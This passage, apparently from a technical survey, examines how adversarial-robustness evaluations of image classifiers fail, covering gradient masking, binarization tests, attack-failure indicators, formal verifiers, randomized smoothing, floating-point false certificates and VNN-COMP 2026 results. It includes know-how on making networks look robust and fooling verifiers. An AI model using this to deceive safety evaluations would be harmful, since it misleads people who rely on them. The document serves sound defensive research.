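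The one-dimensional network that had learned to mislead FGSM illustrates the test. Its margin is $1 + t$ to the left of the input and $1 + t - 6t^2$ to the right, and the budget is 0.6. We treat this margin as the network's only feature, let the inner points reach 90% of the budget, and place the limit point at $t = 0.6$. The feature is at least $-0.21$ at every inner point and $-0.56$ at the limit point, so a threshold of $-0.4$ separates the limit point from the inner points. PGD starts at $t = 0$, where the feature decreases to the left, and ends at $t = -0.6$, where the feature is 0.4. It misses the planted example and fails the test. If the limit point had been $t = -0.6$, no threshold would have separated it from the inner points, and the test would have skipped the image.

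The test also needs a control, because planted examples may be so easy to find that any attack passes. Zimmermann and colleagues draw about as many random points within the budget as the attack makes queries, and measure how often at least one is in the second class. In the one-dimensional example, about 2% of the range is in that class, so 20 random points include at least one such point 36% of the time, while PGD never finds one. An attack that does no better than random sampling gives almost no evidence of robustness.

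The experimenter can make the test harder by training on more inner points, planting fewer limit points, or moving the new boundary closer to the limit points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If no setting achieves this, the attack fails the test. Even if one does, the attack must succeed much more often than random points do at that setting.

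The difficulty also determines how large an error in distance must be for the test to detect it. Suppose an attack overestimates every distance by a factor of two. If the planted boundary lies at 90% of the budget, the attack needs 1.8 times the budget to reach it, so it fails, but if the boundary lies at 40%, the attack needs only 80% of the budget and passes.

### Which published evaluations failed

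Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all with $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed the test. Later attacks had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of the two, a training method by Sarkar and others, scored 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code had left the network's batch normalisation layers in training mode, so its behaviour changed during the attack. Freezing these layers and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0. Robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

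The other was a detector by Yang and others, which rejects inputs that look adversarial. An attack on such a defence must change the class without triggering the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples pass the detector. In the inverted version, the detector rejects them, and the attack must find a rejected input. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the regular version if the detector rarely rejects anything, but it should then fail the inverted one. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary input scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

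Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, by Sen and others, the attack targeted the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it corrected the mistake on some misclassified images. The test could not detect this because its two-class network classifies every original image correctly, which makes the two labels the same. In the other, by Zhang and Wang, Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test hard enough. Random points, used as a control, succeeded more than 75% of the time, which showed that passing meant little.

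A low score doesn't show how far the published robustness is from the true value. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had drastically reduced their targets' measured robustness. For a defence by Mustafa and others, the original PGD attack left 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As the planted boundary moved closer to the limit points, the success rates of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB still succeeded every time. The harder settings separated FAB from APGD, although APGD was already strong enough to discredit the defence.

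An evaluation must pass this test to be reliable, but passing doesn't prove that it is. The planted boundary may be easier to reach than the real one, and the new last layer removes any masking that the old one caused. The test also has to imitate unusual last layers, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may be impossible for some designs.

### Indicators of attack failure

The binarization test can show that an attack is too weak without showing why. Pintor and colleagues instead look for six specific faults, each with its own indicator and remedy:

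| Indicator | What it detects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over random draws, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
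| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on perturbation size | Change the loss function |

Some of the remedies are easy to automate. Silent success affected the PGD code in four widely used packages, including Foolbox and ART, and a small wrapper that stores the best point found corrects it. The indicator for incomplete optimisation tracks the best loss so far and measures what share of its total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the best loss improved by 4 in total and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, the share is 5%, above the 1% threshold. Transfer failure and unconstrained attack failure are easy to detect,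 but correcting them usually requires designing a new attack.

Pintor and colleagues tested seven defences whose original evaluations were known or suspected to be weak, using 100 images for each. They also ran APGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss. The table gives the lower robust accuracy of those two runs for comparison:

| Defence | Faults in the original evaluation | Original | APGD | After repair |
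|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% |
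| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 3% |

For JPEG compression, the first two percentages come from attacks made on the undefended network and transferred to the defended one. With 100 images, the sampling error can be about 10 points either way, so the one-point differences between APGD and the repaired attacks are not meaningful, though the large drops are. No indicator flagged a fault for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, which PGD left with 0% and 48% accuracy, respectively.

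APGD broke four of the seven defences without any diagnosis, but it did much worse than the repaired attacks on k-Winners-Take-All and JPEG compression. On Deep Neural Rejection, APGD left 20% robust accuracy with the DLR loss and 2% with cross-entropy, because the network's scores became almost equal, which brought the denominator of the DLR loss close to zero. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All had not finished optimising on some images and failed on some even with no limit on the perturbation size, so the 9% robust accuracy it measured may be too high.

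Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six more models, most of them from RobustBench. The only indicator triggered was unconstrained attack failure, on two to ten of the ten images they checked for each model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. This is too strong for robust accuracy at 8/255, because an attack may get stuck far from the image and still work well within a small budget. The failure is more serious for measuring distance, because an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation gives no upper bound on the image's distance to the boundary.

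A warning from the indicators is stronger evidence than the absence of one. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that none remain. In the one-dimensional example above, the gradient is available, the loss is stable, PGD converges, and an unlimited search reaches a boundary at $-1$. None of the indicators would show a fault, even though the measured distance is twice the true one.

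### Checking the gradient against measured changes

A finite-difference check tests whether the computed gradient describes how the loss changes. It takes a direction $v$ of length 1, moves a small half-step $\eta$ each way, and compares

$$\frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta} \quad \text{with} \quad v \cdot \nabla L(x).$$

The check's result depends on the half-step. Goodfellow's staircase with 255 steps, $h(t) = \mathrm{ceil}(255t)/255$, follows the line $h = t$ in small jumps, but its computed gradient is zero. At $t = 0.5$, the middle of a stair, a half-step of 0.0001 stays on that stair, so the measured slope is also 0 and agrees with the masked gradient. A half-step of 0.01 runs from 0.49 to 0.51 and crosses six edges, which gives a slope of $(6/255)/0.02 \approx 1.18$. At $t = 0.501$, the same half-step crosses five edges and gives 0.98. Both values are close to the overall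 slope of 1, which shows that the zero gradient is misleading.

| Half-step | Chance of crossing an edge | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5% | 0, or 19.6 across an edge |
| 0.001 | 51% | 0, or 1.96 across an edge |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.98 or 1.18 |

If the starting points are random, the average slope is 1 at every half-step. Small half-steps can therefore expose the staircase too, but only if the researcher checks many points and doesn't discard the rare large values as noise or hide them by taking a median.

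The check can miss saturation at any practical half-step. If a distilled network's cross-entropy loss rounds to zero at both $x + \eta v$ and $x - \eta v$, the measured slope is zero, which exactly matches the vanished gradient. As with attacks, using the logits avoids this if only the softmax saturates.

The check also cannot detect a correct gradient that leads away from the nearest boundary. At $t = 0$ in the one-dimensional example, the slope measured with a half-step of 0.01 is 0.97, close to the computed slope of 1, so the gradient passes.

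### The check in DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used finite differences to argue that their defence, DRIFT, does not mask gradients. It places one of four small learned filters, chosen at random, in front of an ordinary image classifier. Training makes the gradients through the four filters point in different directions, so a perturbation computed through one filter should be less effective against the others.

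Guesmi and Shafique compared computed and measured slopes for a vision transformer on ImageNet images, using ten random directions per image and half-steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median differences between the two slopes were 0.0056, 0.0077 and 0.0048, respectively, and 95% of the differences were below about 0.041 at every half-step. The median gradient length was 1.67. They conclude that the gradients are informative and not masked.

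These differences are small compared with 1.67, the slope along the gradient itself, but not compared with a typical slope along a random direction. The usual input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 coordinates, so that typical slope is only $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.004$. The median error is at least as large as the slope that the check was supposed to confirm. If the software had returned a gradient of zero, the differences would also have been about 0.004.

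Their plot of the loss around one image supports this estimate. The loss changes by only 0.00004 to 0.00005 across a square that spans $6/255$ along each of two random directions, which implies slopes of about 0.002 or less.

These numbers are not enough to conclude that DRIFT masks its gradients, because the check used BPDA with the identity function in place of the filters, and this substitution could cause much of the mismatch. The substitution also means that the check did not examine the gradient used in the strongest attacks. On the same transformer, PGD with EOT alone left 56.74% robust accuracy, compared with 64.17% when the attack also used BPDA. A more useful test would differentiate through the filters and measure the slope along the computed gradient, where the expected slope is large enough to detect.

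The check also used the same random filters on both sides of each difference. Fixing the filters is sensible for testing whether a gradient is correct, but it removes the disagreement between filters that makes DRIFT hard to attack. Each filter's gradient could pass the check even if an attack that switches between filters makes little progress.

In Guesmi and Shafique's results, robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 fell from 57.62% with five random draws per step to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with 20, and it was still falling at that point. Their main comparison uses five draws, so its 56.74% is at least 18 points too high. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could also compute the exact average from four gradients instead of relying on random draws.

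### Inferring informative gradients from transfer attacks

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) used indirect evidence to argue that the gradients of EMS-YOLO, a spiking neural network that detects objects, are reliable. Its units send a pulse when their accumulated input, the membrane potential, passes a threshold. This threshold function has zero slope almost everywhere, so training uses a smooth substitute for its gradient, much as BPDA does.

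Ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.528 to 0.042, but removed only 29% of its detections. APGD with 100 steps removed 89% of the detections but left mean average precision slightly higher, at 0.056. A stronger attack that reduces accuracy less can be a sign of gradient masking, so Kang and Baek give three arguments against masking.

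Their main argument is that perturbations transferred from other detectors had almost no effect. A transferred attack that beat the direct one would have been one of the five warning signs of masked gradients published in 2018. The transferred attack's failure rules out only that sign, and perturbations may transfer poorly between spiking and ordinary networks regardless of gradient quality.

The statistic that summarises these transfers is also hard to interpret. It is the percentage of accuracy lost minus the percentage of detections lost, so it can be near zero whether an attack does no damage or destroys both. For an ordinary detector under direct PGD, it was $-3.7$, although the attack had removed 95.9% of the accuracy and 99.6% of the detections.

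Kang and Baek also extended the attack with a term that disturbs the membrane potentials. This raised the accuracy loss from 92.0% to 94.4% on EMS-YOLO and had no measurable effect on three other spiking detectors. The increase is weak evidence about the gradients because it equals only about 0.013 in mean average precision, while accuracy without an attack varied by up to 0.03 between runs.

The third argument, that longer attacks removed more detections, is more convincing. The attack minimises the total confidence of the detections, so removing more of them means that its gradients were useful for that objective. The small rise in accuracy could also be explained without masking, since the attack wasn't designed to reduce accuracy.

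Together with the collapse in accuracy under PGD, this shows that the gradients are not completely useless, but they could still be partly misleading, so that the attack needs a larger perturbation than necessary. Kang and Baek leave query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work, and either could find closer adversarial examples. A finite-difference check with several half-steps would test the substitute gradient more directly.

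### Automated screening in AUTO-ART

Before running its main attacks, Talluri's AUTO-ART package measures the average gradient length, the difference between white-box and black-box results, and how much the gradient changes when slight noise is added to the input. If at least two of these measurements exceed their thresholds, the package marks the evaluation as unreliable and changes its choice of attacks.

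The evidence for this screening is limited. In the experiment that removes one component at a time, Talluri defines the 92% rate as the share of 12 known masked configurations that the package flagged (which would be 11 of the 12). It doesn't measure the share of flagged models that were masked. The rate fell to 67% without the gradient-length signal and to 83% without the comparison of white-box and black-box attacks. But Talluri chose the gradient-length threshold to reach at least 92% on those same 12 configurations, so the result doesn't show how well the package would do on new ones.

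The screening may also raise false alarms. The gradient-length signal flagged two of ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. One was the fast adversarial training model from Wong and colleagues, whose robust accuracy is 43.21% under AutoAttack. Wong and colleagues had reported 46.06% under PGD, only about three points higher, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is at least as large on regular TRADES networks.

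By its published definition, the package could miss the simplest form of masking, a staircase function with zero gradients. The gradient-length signal detects only long gradients, and adding noise to the input leaves the gradients at zero. Only the comparison of white-box and black-box attacks could exceed its threshold, and one signal is not enough for the package to report masking. Pintor and colleagues' indicator for unavailable gradients would flag the same model immediately.

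AUTO-ART also computes RDI, a score based on how well the network's features separate the classes. Computing it takes about a thirtieth as long as running AutoAttack, and its ranking of the ten models agreed well with AutoAttack's (rank correlation 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, RDI uses only unperturbed images and doesn't measure distance to the decision boundary. Such a score can help researchers decide which models to test first, but they can't use it to confirm that an attack's distance is accurate.

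The full AUTO-ART package took 863 seconds on a large network, compared with 5,420 for AutoAttack. The two tests are not equally strong, because AUTO-ART's default attacks include older ones such as FGSM and DeepFool. Talluri acknowledges that the experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data.

Designing an attack for an unfamiliar defence remains harder to automate than screening. Talluri cites AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark in which language-model agents try to break published defences. The agent that did best on simplified, exercise-style tasks succeeded on 75% of them but only 13% of real implementations, while another model reached 54% and 21%. Newer models may do considerably better, but these gaps suggest that success on simplified defences poorly predicts success on research code.

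## Verified distances: bounds that do not depend on an attack

The checks described so far can show that an attack is weak, but they cannot prove that it found the nearest boundary point. A verifier works from the network's formula and tries to prove that every point within a given distance of the input gets the same class as the input. If it succeeds, that distance is a lower bound on the minimal distance. Given enough time, a complete verifier will find either a proof or an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier is faster but leaves some inputs undecided.

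### Exact distances from on-off variables

Many networks consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which output $\max(z, 0)$ for an input $z$. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this to compute the minimal distance with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ for every allowed perturbation. They add a variable $a$, which is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on, and replace $y = \max(z, 0)$ with four linear constraints:

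$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1 - a).$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $y$ to be 0. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $y$ to equal $z$. The solver minimises the size of the perturbation, subject to these constraints and the requirement that the class changes. The objective is linear for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms and quadratic for $\ell_2$.

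A single ReLU unit is enough to imitate the earlier network that had learned to mislead FGSM:

$$g(t) = 1 + t - 6\max(t - 0.25,\, 0).$$

A gradient search from $t = 0$ again finds the boundary at $-1$, although the nearest one is at 0.5. The mixed-integer program covers both settings of the unit. With the unit off, the margin is $1 + t$, which is zero at $-1$. With the unit on, it is $2.5 - 5t$, which is zero at 0.5. The solver returns 0.5 without using the gradient at the input.

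A network with $n$ undecided units has up to $2^n$ settings. Solvers rule out most of them in groups, but the running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. To reduce $n$, Tjeng and colleagues first bound every unit's input, since a unit whose input cannot change sign within the region needs no on-off variable. One of their MNIST networks, trained to be easy to verify, had 4,804 units. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, only 121 units per image were undecided on average, and each image took 3.5 seconds. The same architecture trained on PGD examples had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds.

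Verifying the largest network they tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units that had again been trained for verifiability, took 15 seconds per image. These tests used a fixed perturbation budget. To compute exact distances, they used much smaller networks, with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, says the exact method requires a prohibitive amount of computation for large, normally trained networks.

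### What exact distances revealed about attacks

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far the Carlini–Wagner attack's distances are from the true minimum. Their MNIST network had only 24 units per hidden layer. They used Reluplex, a complete verifier that decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. Starting from the attack's distance as an upper bound, they bisected until the upper and lower bounds were within 0.001 of each other. They did this for ten images and all nine wrong classes, on an ordinary network and on one trained with PGD examples:

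| Network | Norm | Cases solved | Carlini–Wagner distance | Exact distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained | $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained | $\ell_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Reluplex finished only six cases on the ordinary network in $\ell_1$, too few for a useful average. The cases it solved were also the easier ones. On the same network in $\ell_\infty$, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the solved cases and 0.063 for all 90, so the attack's error on the more distant examples is unknown.

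Many individual errors were larger than these averages. The exact distance was often 30% or 40% below the attack's estimate, so the attack had overestimated it by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. When Carlini and colleagues examined the worst cases, they found that the gradient had at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Gradient descent converged to that example after a small step in the right direction, but random steps did not help much. For the digit 9 on the PGD-trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% below the attack's estimates. The average reduction was just as large on the ordinary network, however, so an attack can overestimate the distance even when no defence masks the gradients.

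Exact distances can also settle whether a defence worked. For the 35 cases that Reluplex solved on both networks in $\ell_\infty$, PGD training raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both averages by about the same proportion, so its comparison of the networks was nearly right. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the exact distance fell after training, by 12.8% on average.

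Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on robust accuracy. Their verifier settled every test image for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different $\ell_\infty$ budget. The table converts their error rates into accuracies:

| Budget | Estimate from PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
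| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

PGD's overestimate grows from 0.3 to 9.8 percentage points. PGD mostly missed images whose minimal distance was close to the budget, probably because few starting points lead to an adversarial example when only a small part of the allowed region contains one. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could make a network look robust when tested with PGD, even though it isn't, by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget.

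### Bound propagation

Incomplete verifiers save time by replacing each undecided unit with two straight lines, one above it and one below. Fast-Lin, from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, uses two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u - l}\, z \;\le\; \max(z, 0) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l).$$

Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear function that is never above the margin in the region. Its minimum over a ball has a simple formula, the same one that gave the exact distance for a linear classifier. If the minimum is positive, no perturbation in the ball changes the class. Repeating this for different radii gives the largest radius the method can prove.

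For the one-unit network above, when $\varepsilon > 0.25$, the linear lower bound over inputs in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ runs from $1 - \varepsilon$ at the left end to $2.5 - 5\varepsilon$ at the right end. Both values are positive when $\varepsilon < 0.5$, so the method proves the true distance of 0.5 even though the gradient at the input points the wrong way.

The result is usually looser. For example, the margin $1 - 2t + \max(t, 0)$ is positive at $t = 0$ and reaches zero at $t = 1$. On a symmetric interval, Fast-Lin's lower line for the unit is $t/2$. This gives a lower bound of $1 - 1.5t$ on the margin, so the verified distance is only $2/3$. In deeper networks, loose bounds on one layer widen the bounds on the next.

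Any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is also valid, and a slope of 1 would have given the exact distance here. CROWN extends the approach to other activation functions. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a bad gradient at this stage can only make the proven distance too small, not produce a false proof.

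Goodfellow's staircase cannot make this kind of verifier overestimate the distance either. The function $h(t) = \mathrm{ceil}(255t)/255$ has zero slope almost everywhere, but it always lies between $t$ and $t + 1/255$. A verifier can use those two lines as bounds that account for every jump. If the margin is $0.3 - h(t)$ and the input is $t = 0$, the lower bound on the margin is $0.3 - t - 1/255$, which proves a distance of 0.296, close to the true distance of 0.298. CLEVER would return its sampling radius. A verifier without bounds for the rounding step must leave the input undecided.

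### Proven bounds and the CLEVER score

Weng and colleagues, several of whom also developed CLEVER, compared Fast-Lin and CLEVER with exact distances from Reluplex on small networks. The proven bounds from Fast-Lin and a related method were two to three times smaller than the exact distances but took less than a ten-thousandth of the time Reluplex needed. Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as close to the true minimum, "albeit without providing certificates". CLEVER can therefore be the more accurate estimate on such networks, but only the proven bound is certain not to exceed the distance.

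In the earlier example, random samples missed a steep region, so CLEVER's score was about 2 although the true distance was about 1.11. The margin in that example can be written with one ReLU unit as $2 - t - 8\max(t - 1, 0)$. Bound propagation covers every $t$ in the ball, including the steep part, and proves a distance of 1.11.

Tjeng and colleagues confirmed on small MNIST networks that proven bounds can be loose. The best $\ell_\infty$ bound from four incomplete methods, including Fast-Lin, was less than half the exact distance. Weng and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an $\ell_1$ bound within a factor of about $0.99 \ln n$ of the true distance for every ReLU network with $n$ units, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9.

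Loose bounds make a robust network look fragile, the opposite of the error that masked gradients cause. They can also make one network look better than another merely because it is easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights in an MNIST network to zero, then rescaled the rest. The network's proven robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 rose from 69.2% to 81.7%. The upper bound from adversarial examples fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.0%, so the network itself may not have become any more robust.

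### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers by replacing the classifier with a more predictable one. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight $\ell_2$ guarantee for this classifier. In its common form, the certified radius is

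$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, $\underline{p}$ is a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most common class, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p} = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The linear case explains the formula. If the input is at distance $D$ from a flat boundary, only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and the noisy copy stays on the original side with probability $\Phi(D/\sigma)$. Setting this probability to $\underline{p}$ and solving for $D$ gives the radius. A flat boundary is the worst case for a given probability, so if the true probability is at least $\underline{p}$, no perturbation smaller than the radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer, whatever the shape of the original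 network's boundary.

Masked gradients cannot inflate the radius certified by randomized smoothing, because the method only counts the labels the network predicts under random noise. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Suppose the original network misclassifies a tiny region at distance 0.1 from an image. Random noise almost never lands there, so the smoothed classifier may still have a certified radius of 0.64. Using that radius as the original network's distance to its decision boundary would overstate the distance more than sixfold.

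The guarantee is also probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, because the true probability has to be estimated from samples. At 99.9% confidence, the method may issue a certificate with too high a probability bound for up to one image in a thousand. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound is about 0.87 and the radius 0.56. With 90,000 of 100,000, the radius is 0.63. The number of copies also limits the largest radius the method can certify, even if every copy receives the same label:

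| Noisy copies | Largest radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Increasing $\sigma$ raises this limit, but the network then has to recognise noisier images. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise in a typical pixel is about half the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence had worked on that dataset. The radius covers much less in other norms. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 coordinates, so an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 contains all $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0013$, a third of one brightness level. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify regions of different shapes, and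 several negative results about the method.

### What current verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition gives the best picture of which networks verifiers can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. When the lines are too loose, it splits the problem into one case with a unit on and another with it off, then bounds each separately. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are its results on some of the benchmarks:

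| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

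The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify, but the benchmark excludes images that CROWN can verify by itself. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

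The traffic-sign networks are a practical test of zero gradients because they use the sign function, which is flat everywhere except at its jump. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. The winner found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remained unresolved. Zero gradients do not produce false proofs, but the jumps can make the bounds too loose to prove anything.

Some networks trained specifically for certification are still too hard. For each of six such networks, the benchmark's developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for two CIFAR-10 networks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255:

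| Network | Accuracy without attack | Proven robust accuracy | Timed out | Possible range of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |

The last column counts the timed-out images first as fragile and then as robust. The ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is more robust, although CNN-7 has the higher proven score by almost six points. The wide network's timeouts alone add up to more than 16 days of computation if run one after another. These tests also cover only one perturbation size, and finding an image's distance by bisection takes a separate proof or counterexample at each step.

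### Floating-point errors in verifiers

A verifier usually proves a statement about a formula in real numbers, but a computer evaluates that formula in rounded arithmetic. In real numbers, $(10^9 + 1) - 10^9$ is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic it is 0, because the representable numbers near $10^9$ are 64 apart. If a network contains such a step, the class it returns can differ from the class in the proof. The verifier's own calculations can lose small terms in the same way. In *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and others used such rounding errors to build a network that a complete verifier wrongly accepted as robust.

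Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), found false certificates without building a special network. They altered 32 test images so that each was only just robust according to MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, then found adversarial examples within the certified distance of altered images. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the altered ones, because its bounds were too loose for these borderline cases. Such looseness gives some protection against rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard also designed a network whose tiny logit differences caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

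*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images, so certificates do not fail only for artificial images. If rounding changes the margin by at most one millionth and the margin falls at a rate of 1, the proven distance is too large by at most one millionth. An error of that size refutes the certificate but hardly affects a distance of 0.1. By comparison, the Carlini–Wagner attack was off by about 12% on average in the $\ell_\infty$ tests. For networks designed to amplify rounding errors, however, the error in the proven distance can be arbitrarily large.

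A verifier can guard against rounding by requiring the margin to exceed the largest possible error, or by using interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the network may run on different hardware that adds numbers in another order, which can change the result. For example, $(10^9 - 10^9) + 1$ gives 1, whereas the earlier order gave 0. A proof for deployed networks has to cover every order the hardware might use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about the difficulties of verifying deployed networks, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is about rounding in certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

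### Tests for false proofs

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. A false proof goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample, so the competition includes problems with known answers. SAT ReLU has 100 networks built from logic puzzles, half with a counterexample and half without. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding.

A wrong answer loses 150 points in the competition, while a correct one earns 10. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58, while PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none. Vibecheck came second, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. These totals combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, and only a false proof makes a lower bound too large. Agate had 955 errors, at least partly because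 of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples.

SobolBox reports a property as true when its search over sampled inputs finds no violation, so, like CLEVER, it can miss a small region. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It gave two wrong answers, both on a benchmark of image generators.

Rounding also complicates the scoring. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001 still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on inputs extremely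 close to the boundary may still depend on numerical details.

In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would catch errors in the verifier's search and arithmetic, but a proof that is correct for the real-number formula could still be wrong for the network as it runs.
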